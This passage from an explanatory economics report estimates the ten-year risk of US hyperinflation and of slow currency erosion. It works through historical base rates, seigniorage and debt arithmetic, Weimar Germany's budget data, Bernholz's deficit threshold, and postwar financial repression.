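The two lower rows rely on hindsight, because nobody can know in advance which countries will avoid war and collapse over the next ten years. A forecaster who starts from 0.8 percent should add something for the chance that the country leaves the class. If that chance were 2 percent and one collapse in five brought hyperinflation (both figures are invented), the forecast would rise by 0.4 percentage points, to 1.2 percent. Hyperinflation also sometimes helps to cause a collapse, and in those cases leaving out the collapsed states removes hyperinflations that should be counted.

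The risk has also varied widely over time. An average country's chance of hyperinflation per decade was about 0.2 percent in 1950–83, 15 percent in 1984–98 and 1 percent since 1999. The recent episodes include two in Venezuela, the second of which began in April 2020, according to Hanke. The overall figure of 4.2 percent describes none of these periods well, so a forecaster has to judge whether the next decade will look more like the 1990s or the 1960s.

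### When a class has no cases

Rich democracies that borrow in their own currency are the closest match for the United States. Twenty-five of them, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and most of western Europe, had no hyperinflations over 75 years, a total of 1,875 country-years. Dividing zero by 1,875 gives a risk of zero, which is too confident because an event can be possible without having happened in 75 years.

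One remedy is to calculate how high the risk could be before a record with no hyperinflation became surprising. If the yearly risk is h, the chance of 1,875 country-years without hyperinflation is (1 − h)^1,875. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for h gives about 0.16 percent a year, or 1.6 percent a decade. This is a 95 percent upper bound, meaning that a higher risk would have produced at least one hyperinflation more than 95 percent of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of observations gives nearly the same answer, a shortcut statisticians call the "rule of three".

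An upper bound is a poor best guess, though, because it sits near the top of the plausible range. The Jeffreys estimate adds half an event and half a non-event to the data, which gives a yearly risk of 0.5/1,876, or about 0.027 percent, and a ten-year risk of about 0.3 percent. Laplace's rule adds one whole event and one whole non-event, which gives a ten-year risk of about 0.5 percent.

With so little evidence, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. Doubling the amount added nearly doubles the estimate, and careful analysis of the data cannot show which rule is better. A forecaster who estimates 0.3 percent should accept 0.5 percent as a reasonable alternative, but would need a specific reason to estimate 5 percent.

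The clean record also includes fewer relevant country-years than it appears to, because members of the euro area have not had a national currency to borrow in since they joined. Excluding a dozen of them from 1999 onward removes about 300 country-years and raises the upper bound from 1.6 to 1.9 percent a decade.

### Country-years are not separate tests

Both estimates treat the 1,875 country-years as independent trials, but a country that was stable in 1974 was very likely to be stable in 1975, so the second year adds little evidence. Outcomes were also partly linked across countries, because the countries had similar institutions, traded with one another, and went 75 years without a major war on most of their territory. A shock large enough to cause hyperinflation in one of them might well have caused it in several, as happened in the ruble zone.

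Survey statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. With 25 countries observed each year and a correlation of 0.17, the divisor is about 5, so 1,875 country-years carry as much information as about 375 independent ones. The upper bound then rises to 7.7 percent a decade and the Jeffreys estimate to 1.3 percent. The 0.17 is only an illustration, because nobody can measure the correlation from a record with no events.

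The same problem affects the classes that do have cases. Counting the 14 entries from January 1992 as one event lowers the all-country figure from 4.2 to 3.1 percent a decade. The higher figure is still the right average for how often a country has suffered hyperinflation. But more than a quarter of the episodes date from that one month, and the average would have been much lower without them.

### Choosing countries before knowing how they turned out

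A list of today's rich countries leaves out countries that used to be rich and then failed. A forecaster choosing countries by income in 1950 would probably have included Argentina and Venezuela. Adding these two countries to the 25 gives three hyperinflations, one in Argentina and two in Venezuela, in 2,025 country-years. That is a rate of 1.5 percent a decade, five times the Jeffreys estimate.

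The starting date also matters. Beginning in 1920 instead of 1950 adds two German episodes and one Austrian, for a total of three in 2,625 country-years, or about 1.1 percent a decade. It is fair to object that Germany after the First World War had little in common with the United States today, but people can usually find such a difference after the fact for every country that had an episode. Excluding each one for its own reason would always leave a class with no episodes.

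Countries that borrow in their own currency can look safer as a group than they are. Investors often stop accepting a currency long before hyperinflation begins, and the government then has to borrow in dollars. By the time prices explode, the country has left the group, so its hyperinflation is not counted there. The remedy is to classify countries by what was known at the start of each decade and keep that classification for the full ten years.

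Even so, a country that can still sell long-term debt in its own currency is in a better position than one that can't, and most of the countries in Hanke and Krus's table were far poorer and far less politically stable than the United States. For a ten-year US forecast, the 0.3 percent from the closest class is a sensible starting point, and the 1.5 percent from the wider comparisons is a reasonable upper figure. A forecast well above that range needs evidence about the United States itself, because the historical frequencies alone don't support it.

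## When government deficits lead to hyperinflation

A government deficit leads to hyperinflation only if the government cannot borrow the money on terms it can afford, the central bank creates the money instead, and people then get rid of the currency faster than the government can print it. The US government ran a deficit of almost $2 trillion in the 2026 fiscal year, and many people who expect hyperinflation cite that figure. A forecaster who starts from the 0.3 percent base rate for rich democracies has to judge how likely those three steps are.

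### How much a government can raise by creating money

Seigniorage is the real revenue a government gains by creating money. If it creates ΔM in a month when the price level is P, it can buy ΔM/P of goods. This revenue equals the growth rate of the money supply, ΔM/M, times the real value of the money people hold, M/P. Faster printing raises ΔM/M, but the inflation it causes gives people a reason to hold less money, which lowers M/P.

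Cagan's 1956 study put this reaction into a formula. People's real money holdings are A·e^(−απ), where A is the amount they would hold with no inflation, π is the monthly inflation rate they expect, and α measures how strongly they respond to it. If inflation is steady and output is not growing, money and prices both grow at the rate π, so seigniorage is:

R = A·π·e^(−απ)

The slope of this curve is A·e^(−απ)·(1 − απ), which is positive when π is below 1/α and negative when π is above it. Government revenue therefore peaks at π = 1/α and falls if inflation rises further.

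Suppose people would hold money worth 10 percent of a year's GDP if prices were stable, and α is 5 months. The rate π compounds continuously, so prices rise by slightly more than π over a month.

| π per month | Rise in prices per month | Money held, percent of a year's GDP | Seigniorage, percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 9.0 | 2.2 |
| 5% | 5.1% | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 10.5% | 6.1 | 7.3 |
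| 20% | 22.1% | 3.7 | 8.8 |
| 30% | 35.0% | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 64.9% | 0.8 | 4.9 |

This government could cover a deficit of 6 percent of GDP with prices rising about 7 percent a month. The most it can collect at any steady inflation rate is 8.8 percent of GDP, so no steady rate would cover a deficit of 12 percent.

The government can collect more for a while because people take time to cut their money holdings. To cover a deficit of 12 percent of GDP a year, it has to raise 1 percent of annual GDP every month. If people hold money worth 3.7 percent of annual GDP, the government has to expand the money supply by about 27 percent in the first month. Once people expect 27 percent monthly inflation, they hold only 2.6 percent, and the government has to expand the money supply by 39 percent. Repeating the calculation gives monthly expansions of 70 percent and then more than 300 percent. This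 rough calculation understates the acceleration because it ignores the further rise in prices as people spend the money they no longer want.

Cagan estimated α at about 5.5 months for Germany in the early 1920s, which implies that seigniorage peaks at inflation of roughly 20 percent a month. German prices rose about 10 billion-fold between August 1922 and November 1923, according to Salemi, or by well over 300 percent a month. Bolivia's inflation also passed the peak, on a smaller scale. According to CORE Econ, Bolivian seigniorage peaked in 1984 and fell in 1985, even though inflation rose to an average of about 11,750 percent that year.

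Delays in tax collection make the problem worse because inflation erodes the value of the tax before the government receives it. Economists call this the Olivera–Tanzi effect. For example, a shop may pass on the sales tax it collects a month or two after the sale. Over two months, the tax loses 17 percent of its real value if prices rise 10 percent a month, and 56 percent if they rise 50 percent a month.

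Suppose the same government spends 26 percent of GDP and would collect 20 percent in taxes at stable prices. If inflation didn't erode its taxes, it could cover the 6 percent deficit with seigniorage at inflation of about 7 percent a month. With a two-month delay in collecting taxes, however, that inflation cuts tax revenue to about 17.3 percent of GDP and widens the deficit to 8.7 percent. At 22 percent a month, the rate that raises the most seigniorage, the government collects 8.8 percent of GDP in seigniorage but has a deficit of 12.6 percent. No steady inflation rate closes the gap. The delay lowers the largest deficit this government could finance steadily, measured at stable prices, from 8.8 to about 3.7 percent of GDP. Other values for A and α would change these figures, but a delay always lowers the limit.

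### When lenders stop lending

A government that can sell bonds does not need to create money to cover its deficit, which is why most large deficits pass without high inflation. In *Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic*, Wallace and Sargent (1981) modeled a government that never stops borrowing. They assumed that the primary deficit (the deficit before interest payments) stays constant, the interest rate on the debt exceeds the economy's growth rate, and lenders will hold only a limited amount of debt. If the central bank keeps money tight, the government has to cover its deficit with bonds. When lenders reach their limit, the central bank has to create enough money to cover both the original deficit and the interest on a larger debt. Bhattacharya and Haslag explain in *Monetary Policy Arithmetic* that the government then prints money faster than if it had done so from the start.

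For example, if a government has debt of 100 percent of GDP, a primary deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP and an interest rate one percentage point above growth, seigniorage of 3.6 percent of GDP would stop the debt ratio from rising. After twenty more years of borrowing, the debt would be about 179 percent of GDP, and stabilizing the ratio would require seigniorage of 4.4 percent of GDP. For the country in the table, ignoring the tax delay, that difference raises steady inflation from about 3.7 to 4.7 percent a month.

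The result depends on whether the government or the central bank gives way. Willem Buiter's *Comment on T. J. Sargent and N. Wallace* points out that the model assumes the government moves first and the central bank follows. For a country with a large debt and an independent central bank, the theory therefore predicts low inflation for as long as lenders keep buying the debt, and then a conflict between the government and the central bank. If the central bank gives way, inflation ends up higher than it would have been. If it refuses, the government has to raise taxes, cut spending or default.

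Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Some Not-So-Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic* (Dotsey, 1996) fitted a model to the US economy and found only a small effect, but federal debt was then a little under half of GDP. *Recalculating Sargent and Wallace's "Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic"* (Werning, 2024) adapted the argument to central banks that set interest rates, as modern ones do, and offered a variant that strengthens its conclusions.

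The assumption about interest rates does not yet hold for the United States. In February the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget estimates for Congress, projected interest of about $1.04 trillion for 2026, or 3.3 percent of the average debt that year. The economic forecasts in CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026) imply that the economy would grow nearly 5 percent in dollar terms. By 2036, the interest rate and the growth rate are both just under 4 percent in the same projections. The debt would then rise each year by roughly the primary deficit, which is slow enough to leave Congress time to act.

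In the fiscal theory of the price level, government debt can cause inflation even if lenders have not reached the limit of what they will lend. The theory treats government bonds much like shares in a company, whose value depends on future profits. If B is the government's debt in dollars, P is the price level and S is the present value of all the primary surpluses that investors expect, then B/P = S. If investors lower their estimate of those surpluses by 10 percent, P has to rise by about 11 percent, even if the central bank has printed no money. If the debt is long-term, bond prices can fall first and absorb some of the loss, and the inflation can spread over several years.

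The theory predicts that an independent central bank cannot fully protect the currency of a country with a large debt. Raising interest rates adds to the government's interest bill, and if nobody expects higher taxes to pay for it, inflation eventually rises. Andolfatto (2021) similarly concluded in *Is It Time for Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic?* that an attempt to lower inflation can backfire without support from the budget. His model also shows how low inflation, low interest rates and large primary deficits can coexist.

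Critics of the fiscal theory object that the equation describes a limit on what governments can spend but doesn't explain how prices are set. The theory is also very hard to test, because nobody can observe the surpluses investors expect, and almost any change in prices fits some change in expectations. Even if the theory is right, it mostly implies outcomes milder than hyperinflation. Halving the expected surpluses would double the price level once. For prices to rise 130-fold in a year, investors would have to write off more than 99 percent of the surpluses they had expected, which is hard to imagine without a political collapse.

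Britain and revolutionary France show how much expected taxes can affect inflation. In a blog post for the Banque de France, Antipa compares how the two countries used paper money to pay for their wars against each other. France backed its notes, the assignats, with confiscated church land, and inflation stayed low at first. The government then suspended payments on its debt, controlled prices by force and failed to find other revenue. Hyperinflation followed in 1795–96, after the price controls ended. In 1797 Britain stopped exchanging paper pounds for gold and did not resume for 22 years, yet monthly inflation never exceeded 8 percent. It introduced an unpopular income tax in 1799, which raised about 20 percent of revenue in the peak years of the war. Unlike France, Britain also had a central bank that represented its bondholders' interests.

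### Germany, 1921–23

Germany's hyperinflation is the best-documented case of the whole sequence. *Weimar Republic Hyperinflation through a Modern Monetary Theory Lens* (Armstrong and Mosler, 2020) reproduces quarterly budget figures compiled by the economic historian Steven Webb, in millions of marks at 1913 prices. The fourth column shows the deficit as a share of spending.

| Quarter | Spending | Revenue | Deficit as share of spending | Cash reparations |
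|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921, first | 2,100 | 1,904 | 9% | 0 |
| 1921, second | 3,635 | 1,819 | 50% | 319 |
| 1921, fourth | 2,019 | 1,103 | 45% | 460 |
| 1922, second | 1,590 | 1,293 | 19% | 177 |
| 1922, fourth | 1,472 | 646 | 56% | 149 |
| 1923, first | 1,682 | 628 | 63% | 99 |
| 1923, third | 3,062 | 415 | 86% | 6 |
| 1923, fourth | 2,730 | 803 | 71% | 0 |
| 1924, first | 2,124 | 1,947 | 8% | 0 |

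German prices had been fairly stable for a year when, in May 1921, the Allies demanded reparations of 132 billion gold marks for the First World War, 50 billion of them unconditionally. The government did not raise taxes enough to pay, and its deficit jumped to about half of spending. A second fiscal shock followed in January 1923, when French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal region. The government supported workers and businesses there while output fell. In real terms, its quarterly deficit grew almost ninefold between the second quarter of 1922 and the third quarter of 1923. Higher spending accounts for about five eighths of that increase and lower revenue for the rest.

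The Reichsbank, the central bank, created the money. It had 173 billion marks of notes in circulation in early July 1922 and 1,984 billion at the end of January 1923. It also lent freely to businesses at rates far below inflation. In September 1923 it charged 90 percent a year, while wholesale prices rose about thirtyfold that month.

Germans fled the mark as Cagan's formula predicts. In the twenty months after Germany accepted the Allied demands, the quantity of notes rose 23-fold and the prices of home-produced goods rose 226-fold, so the notes' real value fell by about 90 percent. Germans turned to foreign currency and gold for saving and trade, but the government refused to accept foreign currency for taxes, partly out of national pride, according to Bagus (2017) in *Review of Monetary Regimes and Inflation*. Notes were so scarce that towns and companies printed emergency money, and the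 amount in use had caught up with the Reichsbank's own issue by the close of 1923.

Germany's hyperinflation ended in November 1923, when the country introduced a new currency, the Rentenmark, and the Reichsbank fixed the dollar at 4.2 trillion old marks. Hjalmar Schacht, the official in charge of the currency, stopped accepting emergency money, and the government lost the right to borrow from the central bank. Speculators who had bet on a further fall in the mark bid the dollar up to 12 trillion marks, but they could no longer borrow marks to pay for their dollars and had to sell at a loss. Real tax revenue more than doubled in the next quarter, partly because taxes no longer lost their value before the government received them.

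Bagus reports that the economist Peter Bernholz saw the Rentenmark as a largely superficial change that worked because people believed in it. The budget seems to have mattered too, since by Webb's figures the deficit fell from 71 to 8 percent of spending within one quarter. Macmillan's *Hyperinflation*, a textbook case study, adds that hyperinflations almost always end alongside budget reforms. The return to stability also brought more bankruptcies. The Reichsbank rationed credit from April 1924, and the monthly number of bankruptcies rose from 68 in March to 1,173 in July.

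### Did foreign debts and the exchange rate come first?

Armstrong and Mosler, who are proponents of Modern Monetary Theory, reject the usual account of Germany's hyperinflation. This school of economists holds that real resources, such as workers and materials, limit what a government can buy with its own currency. They argue that Germany needed foreign currency for reparations and paid more and more marks to get it. In their account, the falling mark raised import prices, wages followed, and the government kept paying the higher prices, all before it turned to printing money. Other accounts in this tradition emphasize lost production, and Germany in 1923 had lost the use of much of the Ruhr.

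The timing partly supports them. In August 1922 the dollar rose by about 160 percent against the mark, while wholesale prices rose by 68 percent. In September the dollar fell slightly, but prices caught up with a rise of 72 percent. However, the exchange rate can also move first because people expect the central bank to print money, so the timing does not prove that the mark's fall caused the rise in prices.

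The spring of 1923 provides a better test. Over February and March, the dollar fell by more than half and wholesale prices rose by only about 6 percent in total, even though the quantity of notes tripled between late January and April. Prices therefore did not simply follow the quantity of notes. But the deficit remained at about 60 percent of spending, and from the end of March to the end of June, the dollar rose sevenfold and wholesale prices sixfold. A stronger currency could hold prices down for only a few weeks while the government went on printing.

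Reparations explain the start of the crisis much better than its worst phase. Cash payments equaled about 37 percent of the deficit from April 1921 to June 1922, but less than 5 percent from July 1922 to the end of 1923. These figures leave out deliveries of coal and other goods, and missed deliveries led to the Ruhr occupation, so the cash figures understate the harm reparations did. The mark was also stable for months before the Dawes Plan of August 1924 rescheduled the payments, although Germany had already stopped paying cash.

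Armstrong and Mosler's claim that high interest rates added to the inflation is weaker. A borrower who paid 90 percent a year while prices rose thirtyfold in a month repaid almost nothing in real terms. Lending at such rates did increase the money supply, but it did so because the rates were far too low.

Foreign debts and lost output mattered in other countries too. Zimbabwe's land reforms led to a collapse in food production, and its exports fell from $3.2 billion in 1997 to $1.9 billion in 2003. Latin American governments had borrowed dollars cheaply in the 1970s, and their interest costs soared when the US policy rate reached 16.4 percent in 1981. In 1987 Mexico had inflation of 132 percent despite a primary surplus of 4.8 percent of GDP, because interest payments turned that surplus into a deficit of 13.5 percent.

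The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Armstrong and Mosler agree that German taxes were too low and that the hyperinflation ended when the government stopped running huge deficits. Foreign debts and lost production often explain why a government cannot balance its budget, and money creation explains how the resulting deficit leads to hyperinflation. Both matter for a US forecast, because the federal government owes dollars, so it does not need to buy foreign currency to pay its lenders, and it has not lost a major industrial region.

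### Bernholz's 40 percent threshold

Peter Bernholz examined 12 hyperinflations and found that each stemmed from a large budget deficit financed by creating money. He concluded that governments cannot sustain deficits of 40 percent or more of their spending without high inflation or hyperinflation. Bagus's review cites a second threshold from Bernholz's book, a deficit of 30 percent of GDP.

A study of hyperinflations can show that large deficits are common beforehand, but not how often large deficits lead to hyperinflation. That would require counting every government whose deficit passed 40 percent, including those that avoided hyperinflation, such as the United States, which has passed that level several times.

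| Fiscal year | Deficit as share of federal spending |
|---|---|
| 1942 | 58% |
| 1943 | 69% |
| 1944 | 52% |
| 1945 | 51% |
| 2009 | 40% |
| 2020 | 48% |
| 2021 | 41% |

The ratio was also between 44 and 55 percent from 1934 to 1936, during the Great Depression. In 1943 the deficit came close to 30 percent of GDP, so the United States nearly reached Bernholz's second threshold. None of these deficits led to hyperinflation, though the 2020 and 2021 deficits, reported in CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025), preceded several years of above-target inflation.

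The usual reply is that those deficits did not last and that the government financed them differently. Wartime deficits stayed above 40 percent for four years, but the budget was in surplus by 1947. The later episodes lasted one year in 2009 and two in 2020–21. During the war, the government sold bonds to the public, rationed goods and controlled prices, while the Federal Reserve held down interest rates on the debt. Some inflation was only delayed, and consumer prices rose about 14 percent in 1947, after most controls had ended.

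The reply about financing is less convincing for 2020–21, when the Federal Reserve's holdings of government debt grew by more than $3 trillion, equal to over half of the two years' combined deficits. However, the Fed bought this debt through quantitative easing and later raised rates sharply, which a central bank that had to finance the government could not have done.

The word "sustain" also makes Bernholz's claim hard to test. If a country cuts its deficit after four years, a defender can say the deficit was not sustained. A forecaster needs a more precise version, such as a ratio above 40 percent for at least three years, with the central bank financing most of the deficit and unable to stop.

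Even then, the ratio may give little warning. By Webb's figures, Germany's deficit was about 37 percent of spending in the year to June 1922, just before hyperinflation began. It passed 60 percent only afterwards, when the tax delay and the Ruhr crisis had widened the deficit. A very high ratio is therefore partly a result of hyperinflation as well as a cause.

### Where the United States stands

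The US federal government spent $7.40 trillion in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, according to Treasury figures in Reuters' *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026). The $1.99 trillion deficit was therefore about 27 percent of spending, up from 25 percent in 2025. It equaled 6.2 percent of GDP, about a fifth of Bernholz's second threshold.

The ratio would reach 40 percent if spending rose by about $1.6 trillion, to $9 trillion, with revenue unchanged, or if revenue fell by about 18 percent with spending unchanged. A deep recession or a major war could cause either change. The ratio passed 40 percent in 2009 and 2020, and it may well do so again within ten years. On past experience, passing 40 percent should barely change a forecast of hyperinflation by itself.

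A single month's deficit can be a poor guide to the annual total. *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year* (Rainey, 2026) reports an estimated deficit of $409 billion for October 2026. Twelve months at that rate would total $4.9 trillion, but September's deficit was only $27 billion. October's deficit was $125 billion larger than a year earlier, which raises the ratio for the latest twelve months to about 28 percent.

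The debt is a bigger concern than the yearly ratio. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026) put debt held by the public at $32.3 trillion, or 100 percent of GDP. The often-quoted total of more than $40 trillion also includes debt the government owes its own trust funds, such as Social Security's. The same estimate put interest at a record 3.4 percent of GDP, leaving a primary deficit of about 2.8 percent.

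CBO (2026) projected in February that the debt would reach 120 percent of GDP by 2036, above the record of 106 percent set in 1946. The Committee, which campaigns for smaller deficits, expects the debt to be even higher because interest rates have risen and a Supreme Court ruling has cut tariff revenue. A growing interest bill raises the risk of fiscal dominance. But fiscal dominance is more likely to produce years of moderately high inflation than hyperinflation, because the government can gain a good deal from inflation long before people abandon the dollar.

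### A checklist for adjusting the base rate

Saboin-García compared countries with and without hyperinflation on 62 variables. Hyperinflation tended to occur where the rule of law was weak, governments were unstable, domestic conflict was common and the military was more involved in politics. These conditions are often found together, so a forecaster who multiplies the risk separately for each one will count the same underlying risk several times.

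| Condition | Raises the forecast | United States in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Financing | Central bank pays for the deficit and cannot refuse | Treasury sells bonds to investors; the Fed raised rates in September |
| Deficit | Above 40 percent of spending for several years | About 27 percent |
| Currency of the debt | Large debts in foreign currency | Dollars |
| Taxes | Late payments lose much of their value | Employers withhold much of the income tax from pay; inflation is 3.7 percent |
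| Production | War at home or a collapse in output | Neither |
| Institutions | Weak rule of law, unstable governments | Stronger than in most past cases; political pressure on the Fed is the main risk |
| Trust in the currency | People save and set prices in foreign money | People in other countries often save in dollars |

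## How likely slow currency erosion is

A government that owes too much can reduce its debt burden more easily through slow currency erosion than through hyperinflation. If inflation stays a few points above the interest rate on its debt for years, the debt shrinks relative to the economy while people keep using the currency.

### How inflation shrinks a debt

Suppose a government's primary balance is zero, so it borrows only to pay interest. Its debt then grows each year by the interest rate, i, while GDP in money terms grows with both inflation, π, and real growth, g. The ratio of debt to GDP, d, changes as follows:

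next year's d = d × (1 + i) / ((1 + π) × (1 + g))

If a government's debt is 100 percent of GDP, interest is 3 percent, inflation is 5 percent and real growth is 2 percent, then after one year a debt of $100 becomes $103 and an economy of $100 becomes $107.10. The debt ratio falls to 96.2 percent. After ten years it is 67.7 percent, even though the government has repaid nothing and owes 34 percent more dollars than at the start. Real growth explains about half of the fall, and the rest comes from lenders' losses because inflation exceeds interest. A bondholder who reinvested all the interest would have lost about 17.5 percent in real terms.

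| Interest rate | Inflation | Primary deficit, share of GDP | Debt after ten years, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 0 | 68% |
| 3% | 2% | 0 | 90% |
| 6% from the first year | 5% | 0 | 90% |
| 3%, rising to 6% as a fifth of the debt matures each year | 5% | 0 | 83% |
| 3% | 5% | 2.8% | 91% |

The government gains nothing from a three-point rise in inflation if lenders immediately demand three more points of interest. If they can demand it only when old bonds mature, the government gains about 8 percent of GDP over the decade. If it can hold the interest rate at 3 percent throughout, it gains about 23 percent. A primary deficit of 2.8 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States has now, would cancel the larger gain.

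### Financial repression after 1945

Rich countries held interest rates down after the Second World War through what economists call financial repression, meaning rules and policies that keep interest on government debt below the rate inflation would otherwise require. *The Liquidation of Government Debt* (Reinhart and Sbrancia, 2014) describes its two main parts as capping interest rates and leaving savers with few better places to put their money.

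During World War II, the U.S. Federal Reserve agreed to buy government debt at prices that kept yields at 3/8 percent on three-month bills and no more than 2.5 percent on the longest bonds. It kept long-term rates low until March 1951. Regulation Q limited the interest banks could pay depositors, and Americans could not legally hold gold bullion from 1933 until the end of 1974. In 1951 the Treasury offered to swap long-term bonds for new ones that paid slightly more but that investors could not resell. William McChesney Martin, a Treasury official who soon became chairman of the Fed, called this "an attempt to lock up as much as possible of these longer-term issues."

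Reinhart and Sbrancia measured the gain to governments in two ways. The first compares the real interest each government paid with an assumed market rate of 1 to 3 percent. By that measure, 12 countries saved about 1 to 5 percent of GDP a year from 1945 to 1980, and the United States saved 1 to 2.1 percent. These savings depend on the assumed rate, because nearly every country had similar controls and nobody could observe a market rate. The second measure counts only years when the real interest rate was negative, about half the years in the United States. In those years inflation reduced the debt by about 2 percent of GDP a year in the United States and 3.3 percent in Britain. Their 2011 draft put both figures at 3 to 4 percent, so the estimates are sensitive to data and method.

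Surprise inflation seems to have mattered less than the controls. Reinhart and Sbrancia found that only about a fifth of the US years with negative real rates had inflation far above their estimate of what people expected. This share probably understates the surprises, because they estimated expectations with data from the whole period, which nobody had in 1946.

Growth and budget surpluses reduced the debt too. In *Did the U.S. Really Grow Out of Its World War II Debt?*, Acalin and Ball (2023) simulated the US debt with a balanced primary budget, no surprise inflation and no cap on interest rates before 1951. In the simulation, debt fell to 74 percent of GDP by 1974, compared with 23 percent in reality. The 51-point gap reflects both surpluses and low real interest rates, so surprise inflation and the rate cap explain only part of it.

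Financial repression also doesn't always come with high inflation. US consumer prices rose only about 1.4 percent a year from 1951 to 1961, with Regulation Q and the gold ban still in force. A forecaster who expects Congress or the Fed to hold down interest on the debt still has to judge whether inflation would reach the 4 percent average that counts as slow erosion.

### How often decades of 4 percent inflation have occurred

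National price indexes for the G7 countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) give an approximate base rate. In the table, a decade is too close to call if average inflation was within about 0.2 percentage points of 4 percent.

| Decade | Clearly 4 percent or more | Too close to call | Clearly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1960–70 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
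| 1970–80 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1980–90 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 1990–2000 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 2000–10 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 2010–20 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Before 1990, at least 14 of 28 country-decades had average inflation of 4 percent or more, and none of the 21 since then has. The drop coincided with the arrival of inflation targeting, which New Zealand introduced in 1990 and Canada and Britain adopted soon after, though the Fed announced its 2 percent goal only in 2012. Targets can't be the whole explanation, because West Germany and Japan kept average inflation below 3 percent in the 1980s without them.

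High-inflation decades cluster in the longer US record. Of the 103 overlapping ten-year periods that began between 1913 and 2015, 31 had average inflation of at least 4 percent, and they all began in 1913–16, 1937–45 or 1964–81. These were three separate episodes in a little over a century, two of them connected with world wars.

The choice of period matters more than any other. Adding half an event to the record since 1990, as in the Jeffreys estimate for hyperinflation, gives a chance of about 2 percent a decade. But the seven countries faced the same oil prices and the same cheap imports, so their records are not independent. If the 21 country-decades provide only as much information as five independent ones, the estimate rises to 8 percent. A forecaster might settle on 5 percent if conditions since 1990 continue and 50 percent if the earlier conditions return. The overall forecast is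 then 9.5 percent if the earlier conditions have a 10 percent chance of returning, and 18.5 percent if they have a 30 percent chance. A starting range of 10 to 20 percent therefore seems reasonable for the United States, far above the 0.3 to 1.5 percent for hyperinflation.

### How long inflation shocks last

A country that starts a decade with inflation above target has a higher risk of slow currency erosion than one that starts at 2 percent, and US inflation is now 3.7 percent. *One Hundred Inflation Shocks* (Ari, Mulas-Granados and colleagues, 2026) studied 111 episodes in 56 countries from 1973 to 2014 in which inflation rose by at least 2 percentage points within a year. It counted a shock as resolved if, five years later, inflation was back within 1 percentage point of its rate before the shock.

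| Episodes | Number | Resolved within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to the oil crises of the 1970s | 61 | 29 (48%) |
| Other | 50 | 35 (70%) |
| All | 111 | 64 (58%) |

Even the resolved shocks took more than three years to resolve on average. In 42 of the 47 unresolved cases, inflation first fell noticeably and then stalled or rose again, which Ari and colleagues call "premature celebrations". In the oil-crisis episodes, countries that resolved the shock raised short-term real interest rates by about 1 percentage point compared with the years before it, while real rates fell by about 4.5 points in countries that did not. These are correlations, and larger shocks were also less likely to end within five years.

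The US inflation shock that began in 2021 looks like those in the unresolved group. Average annual inflation rose from 1.2 percent in 2020 to 8.0 percent in 2022, fell to 2.9 percent in 2024, and has since risen again. By the study's rule, the shock would count as resolved only if inflation were about 2.2 percent in 2026. The Fed's policy rate, at just under 4 percent, is barely above inflation, so monetary policy is not very tight in real terms.

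However, a shock can be unresolved without leading to slow erosion. A country whose inflation rose from 1 to 3 percent would count as an unresolved case but still be below 4 percent. The sample also includes emerging economies and many countries whose central banks had no inflation target. The study is a good reason to prefer the upper half of the 10 to 20 percent range, but it doesn't justify a forecast of 40 percent.

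### How much the United States could gain

Many predictions of slow erosion assume that a government with a large debt has a motive to inflate because it would benefit. In *Inflating Away the Public Debt?*, Hilscher, Raviv and Reis (2021) used data for the end of 2017 to calculate that the US government could gain surprisingly little from inflation, because of who holds the debt and when it matures.

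Total federal debt was $20.5 trillion, or 103.6 percent of GDP, but private investors held only $9.6 trillion of it, or 49.6 percent of GDP, in ordinary marketable bonds. Much of the rest belonged to government trust funds and the Federal Reserve. If inflation reduces the real value of bonds in the Social Security trust fund, the government gains as a borrower and loses as an owner. Another $1.3 trillion was in inflation-protected bonds, whose payments rise with prices. Foreigners held about two thirds of the privately held debt, and a larger share of the long-term bonds, so they would bear most of the loss.

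The privately held debt also matured quickly, with an average maturity of 5.1 years and nearly three quarters of its value due within five. A bond that matures next year loses value to only one year of unexpected inflation, and the government must then borrow again at a rate that allows for the new inflation. High inflation usually takes several years to build, and by then the government has repaid most of today's bonds.

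Hilscher and colleagues combined these holdings with probabilities from inflation options, which pay out if inflation passes a set rate. They found a 47 percent chance that unexpected inflation would reduce the debt by at least 1 percent of GDP, a 5.5 percent chance of a reduction above 3 percent, and a 0.3 percent chance of one above 4 percent. These are risk-neutral probabilities, which tend to overstate the likelihood of outcomes that investors pay extra to insure against.

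Even so, some of these probabilities now look too low. Option prices implied a chance of no more than 3.2 percent that inflation would exceed 5 percent in any given year of the next ten, but consumer prices rose by 7.0 percent in 2021 and 6.5 percent in 2022. They also implied a chance of less than 1.7 percent that inflation would average more than 4 percent over any period of up to ten years. It averaged about 3.6 percent from the end of 2017 to October 2026, closer to that threshold than the option prices suggested. Two high years from one episode can't prove the probabilities wrong, but they are a reason to adjust them before using them today.

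Financial repression changes the result. Hilscher and colleagues considered an extreme version, in which the government repays maturing bonds with central bank reserves that earn no interest and that holders must keep for a fixed time. They combined this with a permanent rise in inflation of about 1 percentage point.

| Length of repression | Gain from repression | Gain from higher inflation | Total, share of GDP |
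|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 year | 1.4% | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| 5 years | 7.5% | 4.0% | 11.5% |
| 10 years | 13.8% | 4.9% | 18.7% |

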